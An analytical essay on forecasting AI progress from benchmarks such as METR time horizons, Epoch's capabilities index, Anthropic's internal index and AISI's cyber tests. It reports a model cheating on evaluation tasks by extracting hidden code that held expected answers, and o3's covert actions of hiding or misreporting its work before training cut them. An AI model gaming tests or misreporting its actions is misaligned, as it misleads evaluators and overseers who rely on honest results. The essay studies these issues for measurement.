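The answer can also depend on the scale the forecaster uses for the scores. Costa compared six models' results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor. The slope relating the two sets of scores was 1.31 using percentages, 1.98 using their logarithms and 0.98 using log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers). MMLU-Pro also demands more reasoning, so no choice of scale makes the two tests equivalent.

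### How much of the evidence comes from METR

Costa set out to forecast AI milestones from public records but decided that the records were inadequate. The resulting audit covers 62 systems up to 12 August 2026. Estimates of training compute exist for 43 of them and METR horizons for 26, but only seven systems have both. Developers rarely disclose compute for closed models, which the public can't download, and none of the closed models in the sample released in 2026 has an estimate. Forecasts of time horizons from training compute therefore have very little data on the models that matter most.

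The audit also found that 52 of its 71 quantitative results (73%) came from METR's Time Horizon 1.1. These results share tasks, scoring rules and a curve-fitting method, so they can share errors too. The penalty that METR removed in March affected all of them.

The 73% probably overstates how much the field depends on METR. Costa's paper is a single-author preprint, and Costa selected the systems partly for an analysis that needed METR's data. The count of 52 is twice 26, which suggests that it includes each model's 50% and 80% horizons separately, although both come from one curve. Counting each model once would give 26 of 45, or 58%.

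### Ceilings and the newest models

METR's January suite had few tasks that the best models failed and none longer than 30 hours, so it could not measure those models accurately. METR called the suite nearly saturated in February. In May it added Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart, with the warning about measurements above 16 hours.

Adding more long tasks to the test suite reduces the uncertainty in horizon estimates. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its estimated horizon on the old suite and 2.3 times on the new one. The uncertainty was large again for the later Opus 4.6.

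In its March note, METR tried other reasonable ways to analyse Opus 4.6, whose horizon was 12 hours under the standard method. Leaving out publicly available tasks reduced the horizon to about 7 hours, almost entirely because this removed a handful of research tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done well. Leaving out the same tasks changed most other models' horizons by 5% to 10%.

Oddly, a model can get a lower score by doing better on easy tasks. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Removing the occasional failures on easy tasks makes the fitted curve steeper, so it drops below 50% at a shorter task length. This happens because there are too few long tasks to constrain the far end of the curve.

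Errors in the human times may also inflate the newest models' horizons. The longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, since the highest values in noisy data usually are. METR's very rough correction lowers the frontier horizon by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%, and it has little effect on models before Opus 4.5. ErnestScribbler found a bias in the other direction. METR leaves out people's failed attempts, and counting them raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Neither adjustment matters much for a long trend, since even a 30% cut to the newest model's horizon is only half a doubling.

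Half a doubling matters a good deal in a short window, because the models at the two ends largely determine the slope. The table uses the earlier example of three doublings a year and a new model every two months, and assumes the newest score is one doubling too high.

| Window | Models | True doubling time | Estimated doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 24 | 122 days | 119 days |
| 2 years | 12 | 122 days | 113 days |
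| 1 year | 6 | 122 days | 95 days |

If the forecaster gave less weight to models with wide intervals, the newest models would hardly count, even though they are the only evidence on whether the pace has changed recently.

In a note on the method's limitations (METR, 2026), one of the original paper's main authors wrote that many people overstate the precision of time horizons. The danger is greatest for people who study the last few points on the chart.

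### When the score depends on how cheating counts

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, show how far a single scoring decision can move the newest point. METR (2026) tested the model in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The table shows METR's three results and the doubling time each implies since Claude Opus 4.5, seven months earlier.

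| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | about 200 days |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | about 57 days |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given | under 38 days |

One rule suggests progress had slowed to its pace since 2019, while another suggests it was more than twice as fast as METR's fastest January estimate.

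None of the three rules is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting cheating as failure can underestimate capability. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model did not do. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five working years.

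METR did not consider any of the values robust. It used benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. That may be a sensible way to assess risk, but a forecaster can't use the judgment as evidence that the trend continued, because it was partly based on that trend.

Cheating can also distort the trend over several years. If models cheat more often as they improve, METR's standard rule will make capability appear to grow more slowly than it does. If developers then train the cheating away, the next models may appear to improve suddenly. METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat, so a small edit to the instructions could also cause an apparent jump.

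### A possible shared cause of the 2024 acceleration

The ECI and METR's time horizons both began rising faster in 2024. But both measures combine different kinds of tests, and how they combine them could explain part of the acceleration, so neither trend necessarily confirms the other.

METR's January suite has 66 very short tasks and 162 that are mostly much longer. The longer ones may separate models more sharply, because every step in a long task has to go right. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 98% to 99%, its success rate rises by one percentage point on a one-step task, but from 36% to 61% on a 50-step task. METR's formula can't represent this difference, because it gives each model one slope for tasks of every length. Steady improvement could therefore look like an acceleration once models have mastered the short tasks and start gaining on the long ones, which happened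 around that time.

Something similar may have happened in the ECI. Many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared from 2024, just as developers began to release reasoning models. In the index's fit, these benchmarks distinguish between models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, or about twice as sharply in a less constrained fit. The ECI estimates each benchmark's sharpness and should correct for this, but the correction works only if scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve. Adding so many reasoning tests may also have changed what the index measures, in a way that favours reasoning models.

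The effect could be large enough to matter, since Epoch AI estimated that the ECI's growth rate rose by a factor of about 1.9, which is in the same range as the difference in sharpness. WeirdML V2, a single benchmark not combined with any others, showed no acceleration, as expected if this argument is right. This is only weak support because WeirdML V2 has so few early models.

The best reply is that METR found that dropping its short tasks changes time horizons by less than 10%, or about 0.15 doublings. Over two years, the difference between METR's since-2024 rate and its full-record rate is about 4.5 doublings. If the join between short and long tasks had caused most of that difference, removing the short tasks should have had a much bigger effect. However, METR's note mainly covers recent models, and the short tasks matter most for older models' scores. The note also does not cover the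 ECI.

Growth is also fast on the newer suite that Kinniment and colleagues used, so the recent pace isn't limited to the January tasks. But both sides of the argument would expect growth on long tasks, so the new results don't show which side is right. A better test would track models from before and after 2024 on tasks that distinguish stronger models from weaker ones equally well throughout.

For now, the agreement between the two indicators should count for less than two independent measurements would, but the acceleration has not been proven to be an artefact. Even if it is, extrapolating the recent rate could still predict the next METR score correctly, provided future tasks are as sharp as today's long ones. But a correct prediction would not show that the underlying ability had sped up in 2024.

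### Human time and difficulty

Measuring difficulty by human time may also distort results, since tasks that take people roughly 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed results for 26 models and replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. The curve predicted success on unseen groups of tasks better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures. The improvement came largely from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new horizon estimates fell outside METR's original 95% intervals.

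They also estimated an ability score for each model, based on which tasks it solved. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's straight line in effect smoothed over the flat stretch, so its chart may be closer to a chart of ability than of task length.

This makes the flat stretch a less likely explanation for the fast growth in METR's shorter windows than the task times alone had suggested. A model's true time horizon would jump as it crossed that stretch, but METR's published values rise in line with ability. The result doesn't settle the argument about sharpness, because the ability model also assumes that all tasks distinguish equally well between stronger and weaker AI models.

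The relation between human time and difficulty could change again on longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian point out that nothing guarantees it will stay roughly straight beyond the present suite. If tasks that take people 400 hours were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 40, a small improvement would multiply the time horizon by ten. If difficulty instead rose steeply over that range, the horizon would seem to stall while models kept improving. Anyone who extrapolates today's doubling time to month-long tasks also assumes that neither will happen.

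### Linking old tests to new ones

Researchers can connect two versions of a test by running the same models on both, as in Costa's comparison, or by keeping some of the same tasks. Old results show how hard the shared tasks are, so researchers can place the new tasks on the old scale by running new models on both sets. METR's January update had both kinds of overlap, although METR left only 102 of the 155 shared tasks unchanged.

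Seven models are too few for a precise link. Costa calculates that a comparison of that size would reliably detect a stretch only if it was around 25% or more. Detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 models with the same noise and spread of scores, or fewer if they covered the range better. In METR's comparison, two models have horizons of less than ten minutes and the other five have horizons of about an hour or more.

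Companies also withdraw old models, which is partly why METR rescored only 14 of the 33 models it had tested on the first suite. Costa suggests repeatedly testing a fixed group of open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. None of the 35 open-weight systems in Costa's sample has a horizon on METR's January suite, but METR's log shows that it tested several open-weight models in 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. Testing them again on each new suite would give forecasters a lasting reference.

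Changing one thing at a time also helps. Because METR ran some models on identical tasks with both its old and new software, it could separate the software's effect from the tasks' effect. A forecaster can also state in advance which version of a test will decide whether a forecast was right. If METR retires that version before then, the forecaster should convert the forecast using the link between versions and widen the range to include the link's uncertainty.

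Linking the January suite to its successor will be harder for the most capable models. The most useful models for this link are those that both suites can measure well, and the January suite is reliable only for horizons below 16 hours. The best models passed that limit during 2026, so they have no reliable scores on the January suite to compare with their scores on the new one.

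## Differences between models and changes over time

*Heterogeneity across models* means differences between models, developers or model types at the same date. *Inconsistency over time* means that the rate of progress differs between periods. The record score on an unchanged test can start to rise faster because a different family of models has taken the lead, which is easy to confuse with faster progress.

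A simple model keeps them apart:

score = *g*(*t*) + *F* + *M* + *e*

Here *g*(*t*) is the trend that all models share, *F* is the effect of the developer or model type, *M* is how one model differs from the rest of its family, and *e* is measurement error. Heterogeneity is the spread of *F* and *M* at one date, and inconsistency is a change in the slope of *g*. Either can be large while the other is zero.

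### A faster record without faster progress

Suppose family A starts at 100 and gains 10 points a year. Family B enters after one year at 118, eight points above A, and also gains 10 points a year.

| | Month 6 | Month 18 | Month 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 105 | 115 | 125 |
| Family B | not yet released | 123 | 133 |
| Record | 105 | 123 | 133 |

Between months 6 and 18 the record rises by 18 points, though neither family has sped up. A forecaster who projects 18 points a year from month 18 expects a record of 141 at month 30, but the true value is 133. The 8-point error equals B's head start over A. The forecaster is in effect assuming that another family with the same head start will arrive every year.

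Now suppose that all families are identical and speed up from 10 points a year to 20 at month 12. The record goes from 105 at month 6 to 120 at month 18. That rise of 15 points looks much like the rise of 18 in the table, but projecting it forward gives 135 at month 30, which is 5 points below the true value of 140.

Families can also improve at different speeds. If B had existed from the start at 90 and gained 20 points a year, it would have overtaken A at month 12, and the record would then have grown twice as fast even though neither family changed pace. In that case, 20 points a year is the right forecast for as long as B maintains that pace. Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models, which allows for both a head start and a different speed.

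The word "inconsistency" has another meaning in meta-analysis, the statistical method for combining many studies of one question. There it usually refers to I², the share of the variation between studies that exceeds what chance would produce:

I² = (*Q* − (*k* − 1)) / *Q*

*k* is the number of studies. *Q* takes each study's distance from the average, divides it by the study's standard error, squares the result and adds up the squares. (If the formula gives a negative number, I² is zero.)

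If the two families at month 18 are treated as two studies with scores of 115 and 123 and standard errors of 2, each score is two standard errors from the average, so *Q* is 8 and I² is 7/8, or about 88%. I² is the same at month 30, because both families have gained 10 points. If identical families all double their pace of improvement, I² stays at zero. It therefore measures heterogeneity across models and does not detect a change in pace. Calculating I² for growth rates from separate periods, instead of for scores, would make it respond to such a change. But it would still ignore the order of the periods, so rates of 10, 15 and 20 would give the same I² as rates of 15, 20 and 10.

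### Changes in the mix of models

The growth of a total can speed up in a similar way. Suppose one AI company has revenue of $10 billion that doubles every year, and another has revenue of $1 billion that grows fivefold every year. Their combined revenue grows by a factor of 2.3 in the first year, 2.6 in the second and 3.2 in the third. Neither company's growth rate has changed, but the faster-growing one makes up more of the total each year, so a forecaster who looks only at the total would see an acceleration.

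The record also depends on the number of releases, because it is the best result from many models. Suppose models released in the same year scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of five will on average be about 3.5 points above the trend, and the best of twenty about 5.6. If developers go from five releases a year to twenty, the record gains about two extra points over a year or so, even if the typical model improves no faster than before. This gain happens only once, and another two points would require more than a hundred releases a year.

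### METR's study of Anthropic

The distinction matters a great deal for METR's study of Anthropic. Infobae reports that METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to its staff, its records of training data and computing, and results from unreleased models. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025 is based on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI.

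The AECI uses the same statistical method as the public ECI but adds many of Anthropic's private tests. According to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal tests to the public ones, so AECI and ECI scores aren't directly comparable. Anthropic looks for acceleration by fitting a line in two pieces and comparing their slopes.

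Because the study covers one developer, its result can't come directly from differences between companies, but it can come from differences between model sizes. Anthropic had long sold its models in three sizes, of which Opus was the largest. In spring 2026 it introduced a still larger model, Claude Mythos, which may therefore be family B in the example, a new line with a head start.

According to METR's report, quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic appears to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. This compares only the levels at three dates, so it would also be true if Mythos had brought a large one-off jump and progress had otherwise continued at the old pace.

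Anthropic also has a commitment that depends on the answer. It planned to have much stronger security and internal monitoring in place by the time AI sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2. METR's estimate from Anthropic's private numbers was 1.97, Rodriguez reports. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has passed the two-years-in-one threshold, based partly on what it expects from its next models. The benchmark scores alone could not have shown whether it had, because METR's 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8.

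### A jump, a steeper slope, or both

The first evidence for a jump comes from the public models, which thezvi accepts are consistent with one. Anthropic's own analysis in the spring also suggested a jump. A comment on *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post about Mythos, quotes the company's result for Claude Opus 4.7, which came out after Mythos Preview. Anthropic had fitted a line to its eight best models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of about 13.6 AECI points a year, and Opus 4.7 was only about one point above it, within the error bars. If progress had sped up across the whole company by then, the speed-up had not yet reached Opus.

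Model size is also a reason to expect a jump. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes that Mythos costs about five times as much to use, which suggests that it is about five times larger. A developer can get future gains early by making one model much larger, but can't keep increasing size at that rate. The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar argument about METR's result. In Rodriguez's summary, larger training runs usually bring a one-off rise, and after allowing for that, Anthropic's progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

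dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, tried several versions of METR's chart. The one that matched dprkay's expectations has a jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as the line before it. The new slope might plausibly start later, because researchers need time to learn to use a better model and then to train its successor. Starting it ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview raises the figure to 1.69. This is an informal exercise. Claude Opus 5.5 drew the charts, and the post gives no intervals for the slopes.

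| Reading | Slope compared with before | Approximate current slope |
|---|---|---|
| A jump only | 1.0 | 15 points a year |
| A jump and a modest slope change (Ord) | 1.4 | 21 points a year |
| A jump and a larger slope change (the informal reanalysis) | 1.63 | 27 to 29 points a year |
| A slope change only (METR's estimate) | 1.9 | 29 points a year |

The slopes of 27 to 29 points come from dprkay's post. The other two rows use an assumed earlier rate of about 15 points a year, which is 29 divided by 1.9.

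The informal reanalysis and METR's estimate give noticeably different ratios of the new slope to the old one, but nearly the same forecasts. If a slope of 27 to 29 is 1.63 times the old one, the old slope was around 17, not 15. The baselines differ partly because dprkay compares the new line with everything before Mythos, while METR compares it with everything before October 2025. Judging whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold requires the ratio, and therefore the right baseline, while forecasting requires only the current slope and the latest score.

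Ord's reading makes a bigger difference. Over two years it implies a gain of about 42 points instead of 58, and the 16-point difference is about a year of progress at the old rate. It also doesn't require an especially large jump. If models are spread evenly over a window of *L* years, a jump of *J* points halfway through adds 1.5*J*/*L* to the slope of a single straight line fitted to them. Mythos appeared about halfway through the one-year window from October 2025 to October 2026. By this simplified calculation, a jump of about 5 points would be enough to make a slope of 21 points per year look like 29, while a jump-only reading would need about 9 points.

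METR rejects the view that progress only made a one-time jump, as dprkay acknowledges. After such a jump, progress would have returned to its old rate, but with the unreleased models included, scores keep rising faster than before. METR also repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with different benchmarks and without certain models. According to Rodriguez, almost every version again gave about twice the old rate. These checks make it less likely that a fluke in a few scores explains the result, but they are weaker evidence against a jump combined with a smaller increase in the rate of progress, which can produce the same total rise.

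Some of the three unreleased models may also add little new information. The Indian Express reports that their training ended in July (Model 2), August to September (Model 3) and September to October (Model 4). On METR's chart, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 each have the same date as a public model. dprkay infers from this that each pair consists of two versions of one underlying model. The scores within each pair differ by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. If dprkay is right, most of the independent new evidence comes from the finished Model 3 and Model 4.

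METR did not rely mainly on these scores. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris points out that they are only the part of the analysis that Anthropic left unredacted, and METR says the hidden evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. But outsiders can't tell how much of that evidence concerns a lasting change in pace. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them, arguing that details about what is causing the speed-up could help others go faster.

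The public evidence from inside the company is weak. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

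### What the cause implies about the slope

METR estimates that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from using AI in research, though it is very unsure of that figure. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If AI assistance is now the main cause, the faster rate could continue or increase as the assistants improve, whereas a one-off increase in model size would not sustain or increase it.

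Anthropic gave a different explanation for Mythos in the spring. thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3* quotes the company as confident that the gains it could identify came from human research, not AI assistance. Both accounts could be true. Anthropic had weaker models available while developing Mythos, and its test covered only the past, so the test couldn't have detected any later effect of Mythos itself on research.

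METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which seems hard to reconcile with a jump caused by a much larger model. dprkay suggests that METR's statement may concern only the slope. Alternatively, Mythos may have used about as much compute as the long-run trend would predict, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 used much less. Anthropic's compute could then have grown steadily even though its public models came in uneven steps. Neither explanation can be checked without the redacted figures.

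dprkay's own best guess is that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as before, but that the rate was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026. A series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, would mean that progress is still accelerating. dprkay also allows that the apparent pattern may be noise that happens to fit what people already expected.

### Following one family

The most direct check is to measure progress within a family, where the head start *F* does not affect the trend. In the worked example, a line through either family's scores rises 10 points a year, even while the record rises 18.

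For Anthropic, this check has given different results at different times. In the spring, Opus 4.7 was still close to the old trend. When dprkay fitted the main line without the Mythos models in November, it was rising by 34.8 points a year, faster than Mythos. The two trends can't both continue for long, because Opus would overtake the larger and more expensive models.

A likely reason is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of a stronger one. A jump in one family can then spread to another, where it looks like a change of slope. Suppose family A in the example closes half of its 8-point gap with B in six months because its developer trains it on B's answers. A then gains 9 points in those six months, a rate of 18 a year, although the common trend is still 10 a year. dprkay considers such catch-up only a partial explanation, because Opus 5.5 and Model 3 are already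 close to the Mythos line.

Family names are also commercial labels. If the next Opus is larger, a trend line through the Opus models will include some of the effect of size that the check was meant to remove.

### Letting types have different slopes

A regression can estimate the head start and the changes in pace together:

score = *a* + *bt* + *cT* + *d*(*T* × *t*) + *k* · max(0, *t* − *t*₀)

*T* is 1 for the new type of model and 0 for the old one. The coefficient *c* is the new type's head start, and *d* is how much faster it improves than the old type. The term with *k* changes the slope for both types at date *t*₀. The coefficients *c* and *d* measure heterogeneity, and *k* measures inconsistency over time.

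If the new type exists only after *t*₀, its scores alone can't separate *d* from *k*, because both make it improve faster than the old type did before *t*₀. Only old-type models released after *t*₀ can show whether both types sped up. For Anthropic, evidence about a company-wide change therefore has to come from its smaller models, which may have learned from Mythos.

Trends can also differ between types of task. According to Rodriguez, METR notes that scores on mathematics tests haven't been rising much faster, even though AI systems are now solving famous open problems. Applying the 1.9 figure to mathematics scores would therefore probably give forecasts that are too high. Using those scores to forecast progress in mathematics research could underestimate it.

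### Comparing developers

A forecaster can test whether an acceleration in the record depends on one company by leaving out each developer in turn and recalculating the slope. In the worked example, leaving out developer B reduces the record's annual gain from 18 points to 10. METR could not run this test in its study of a single company, but others have compared Claude models with competing models.

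In April, Naam converted Mythos's score to the public index and found that it broke Anthropic's trend but not the trend across all developers. Earlier Claude models had scored well below OpenAI's models, while Mythos scored slightly above them. Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether the comparison was meaningful. thezvi thinks it was, but still prefers to compare Claude models with each other. He argues that if the index tends to underrate Anthropic's models, it should underrate Mythos too, so the fact that Mythos no longer trails reflects real progress.

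Comparing Anthropic's own models helps show whether Anthropic has sped up. Forecasting the overall record requires the trend across developers, because a company that is catching up quickly doesn't raise the record until it takes the lead.

From Gemini 3 Pro's release in November 2025 to Claude Fable 5's the following June, the highest public ECI score rose at about 17 points a year. Anthropic's best score started about three points lower and rose at about 23 points a year. The difference in rates comes entirely from closing that gap, which Anthropic could do only once.

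METR found that Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller relative to other companies' models than relative to its own past. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or may have tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals did. Catching up is unlikely to explain most of the result. An increase from 15 to 29 points a year adds 14 points in one year, and a three-point gap accounts for about a fifth of that if the AECI and ECI scales are roughly alike. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced by what he found.

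### Fixed panels and ordinary models

Another approach is to keep the set of models fixed, as Costa suggests for linking test suites, so that any change in a model's score comes from a change in the test.

This happened with the AECI when Anthropic based its score for Claude Opus 4.8 on 11 evaluations, compared with 25 for earlier launches, as abstatisticalconsulting notes in *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*. The scores of all the earlier models shifted slightly on the new chart, which suggests Anthropic recalculated them on the smaller set. Dividing a slope from a later edition of the index by one from an earlier edition, such as the 13.6 points a year before Mythos, therefore risks some error.

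A forecaster can also track the newest model in each of a fixed set of families, counting only those present at both the beginning and the end of the window. In the example, only family A qualifies between months 6 and 18, so the method gives the correct 10 points a year. But it leaves out new entrants, which are often the models that set records.

Comparing the record with all models on the market is easier but less reliable. A change in the common trend should speed up ordinary models as well as the best ones, so an acceleration only at the top suggests differences between models. However, new families also shift the average, which can make steady progress look too fast or too slow. In the example, the average score of the available models rises by 14 points between months 6 and 18, from 105 to 119, although each family gains only 10. If B's developer also releases a small, cheap model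 that scores 95, the average rises by only 6.

### Too few models in each family

All these checks divide a small dataset into smaller groups. Anthropic publishes the AECI only as a chart, so abstatisticalconsulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses scores read off it one by one. The line before Mythos was fitted to eight models. The new tier has far fewer, and some of them are versions of each other. A separate line for Mythos, with its own level and slope, would fit any two models perfectly, so two Mythos models can't show whether that line is right.

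Individual scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives an interval of 151.5 to 158.4 for Gemini 3 Pro's score, which implies a standard error of about 2 points. If a family has four models spread evenly over a year, each with an independent error of that size, the standard error of its slope is about 2.7 points a year, and that of the difference between two such slopes is about 3.8.

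By that standard, the gap between dprkay's slopes for Opus (34.8) and Mythos (27 to 29) could easily be chance. A change within one family from 15 points a year to 21, as Ord's reading implies, could also easily be chance. A change from 15 to 29, as METR's reading implies, would stand out clearly. Four models before the change and four after would therefore be enough to tell METR's reading from a pure jump, but only just enough to tell it from Ord's.

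Allowing for a jump makes the slope harder to estimate. If the jump comes halfway through the window, the analysis has to estimate the slope from the models on each side separately, which doubles its standard error. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would probably be much wider if the analysis also estimated the size of a jump at Mythos.

A second year of data at the same release pace would reduce the standard error of a family's slope from about 2.7 points a year to 1.1. The jump-only reading predicts that Anthropic's best models will gain about 15 AECI points over the year from October 2026, while Ord's predicts about 21 and METR's about 29. These predictions differ enough that the scores should distinguish between them by autumn 2027, provided Anthropic keeps testing its old models on the same evaluations as its new ones and doesn't introduce another, larger tier before then.

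## Misuse and risk indicators

Risk forecasts use three kinds of indicator: capability, propensity and occurrence. Capability is the easiest to follow over time because researchers can give every new model the same tasks.

### AISI's cyber time horizon

The best-known series comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, often before their release. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies the time-horizon method to hacking. In each task, a model must find and exploit a security weakness in a small, self-contained system. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

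The main figure is the 80% time horizon, with each model limited to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task. This horizon was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, based on models since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI wrote in May that it could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend.

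| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | AISI, November 2025 | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
| 4.7 months | AISI, February 2026 | 5.9-fold | 34-fold |
| 2.8 months | Another revision of the same proportion | about 20-fold | about 400-fold |

Forecasts at the November and February rates differ by a factor of two after about 11 months. If the true rate had since risen to a doubling every 2.8 months, the February forecast would be wrong by a factor of two after seven months. So an organisation that needs to know the horizon to within a factor of two can't safely use any of these rates for much more than half a year. For a two-year plan, the table is better read as a range of scenarios.

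AISI checked how much its February estimate depended on individual models. Leaving out any one of them gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model determined the slope. The check did not test whether the slope would persist, and the next two models were far above the trend.

Some of the first revision may come from the choice of window. AISI gives a starting date only for the February estimate. If the data for the November estimate went further back, they would have included slower years, as METR's long-run rate does. In another series, changing the starting date alone changed the doubling time by a factor of 1.7, the same ratio as between AISI's two estimates. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

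Changing the window could not explain the second surprise. Extrapolating from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes gives 27 to 39 minutes six months later, around the time of Mythos Preview. Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the frontier trend, so it would be fair to double or triple that forecast. But Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or longer, on every attempt and within the token limit.

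Those six tasks were also the only ones of that length, and the longest took 12 hours, so AISI could not determine how far the new horizon extended. The token limit also makes the growth rate harder to interpret. AISI keeps the limit because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon. But newer models gain more than older ones from a higher limit, so the capability of an attacker who can afford more tokens may be growing faster than the published trend.

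### A harder test and a failed forecast

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to complete a whole attack. It has built a series of harder ranges since April 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the newest and hardest one, which imitates a company with strong security controls. Unlike in earlier ranges, the designers did not plant a route for the model to find.

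GPT-6 Astra solved the cybersecurity range in all 11 of its completed runs, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did so in all 12. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The range had taken five months to build, and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. The prediction was wrong, since GPT-6 Astra came out in September of that year.

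AISI also underestimated progress in 2026, even though it kept raising its forecasts during the year, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. Repeated underestimates suggest that each revision was too small, so AISI would have done better to give recent results more weight.

The acceleration may not last. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as seeing no evidence that it will slow down, but the Zero Energy result contains almost no information about the rate of improvement. Scores rose from no successes with GPT-5.6 Sol in June to complete success with GPT-6 Astra in September. On a cyber range with a single pass mark, either a small or a large rise in ability could produce that change. Even 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%.

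Cost can still distinguish between models that always succeed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, against 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The cost fell by a factor of 2.6 between models released about two and a half months apart. Two points can't establish a trend, and OpenAI sets its own prices, but AISI could track cost once the success rate is no longer useful.

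Neither measure is enough to forecast real attacks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the test was easier than reality because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. But AISI thinks the models could do better with bigger budgets or a human helper.

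The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could autonomously compromise some British company networks, but it did not take the test as proof that they could reliably break into any well-defended one. It also advised organisations to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* itself makes projections to 2028, a longer period than an analysis from 2025 would probably have stayed current.

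### When others get the same capability

Misuse depends on who can use a model as well as on what the best model can do. Companies can monitor and restrict a model that runs on their own servers, but anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. The time open-weight models take to match the best closed models is therefore a separate risk indicator.

AISI found that a recent open-weight model was about four months behind the frontier on its short cyber tasks and seven months behind on its cyber ranges. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

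Most practical forecasts can be made without extrapolating this narrowing until the delay disappears. A delay of four to seven months puts an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027, while the older delay of six to ten months puts it between March and July. Both ranges fit the NCSC's forecast that such capabilities will be openly available during 2027. However, the forecast assumes that open-weight models are no further behind on hardened networks than on the easier tests that AISI used to measure the delay.

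### Deception and test awareness

Capability has risen with nearly every generation of models because developers are trying to raise it. Propensity, or how often a model behaves in a particular way, does not consistently rise or fall. Developers reward some behaviours and penalise others, sometimes by accident, so the rate of a behaviour can change sharply within one round of training.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported training OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as hiding or misreporting what it had done. The rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. A trend fitted to earlier models could not have predicted this thirtyfold fall, because it came from a decision to change the training.

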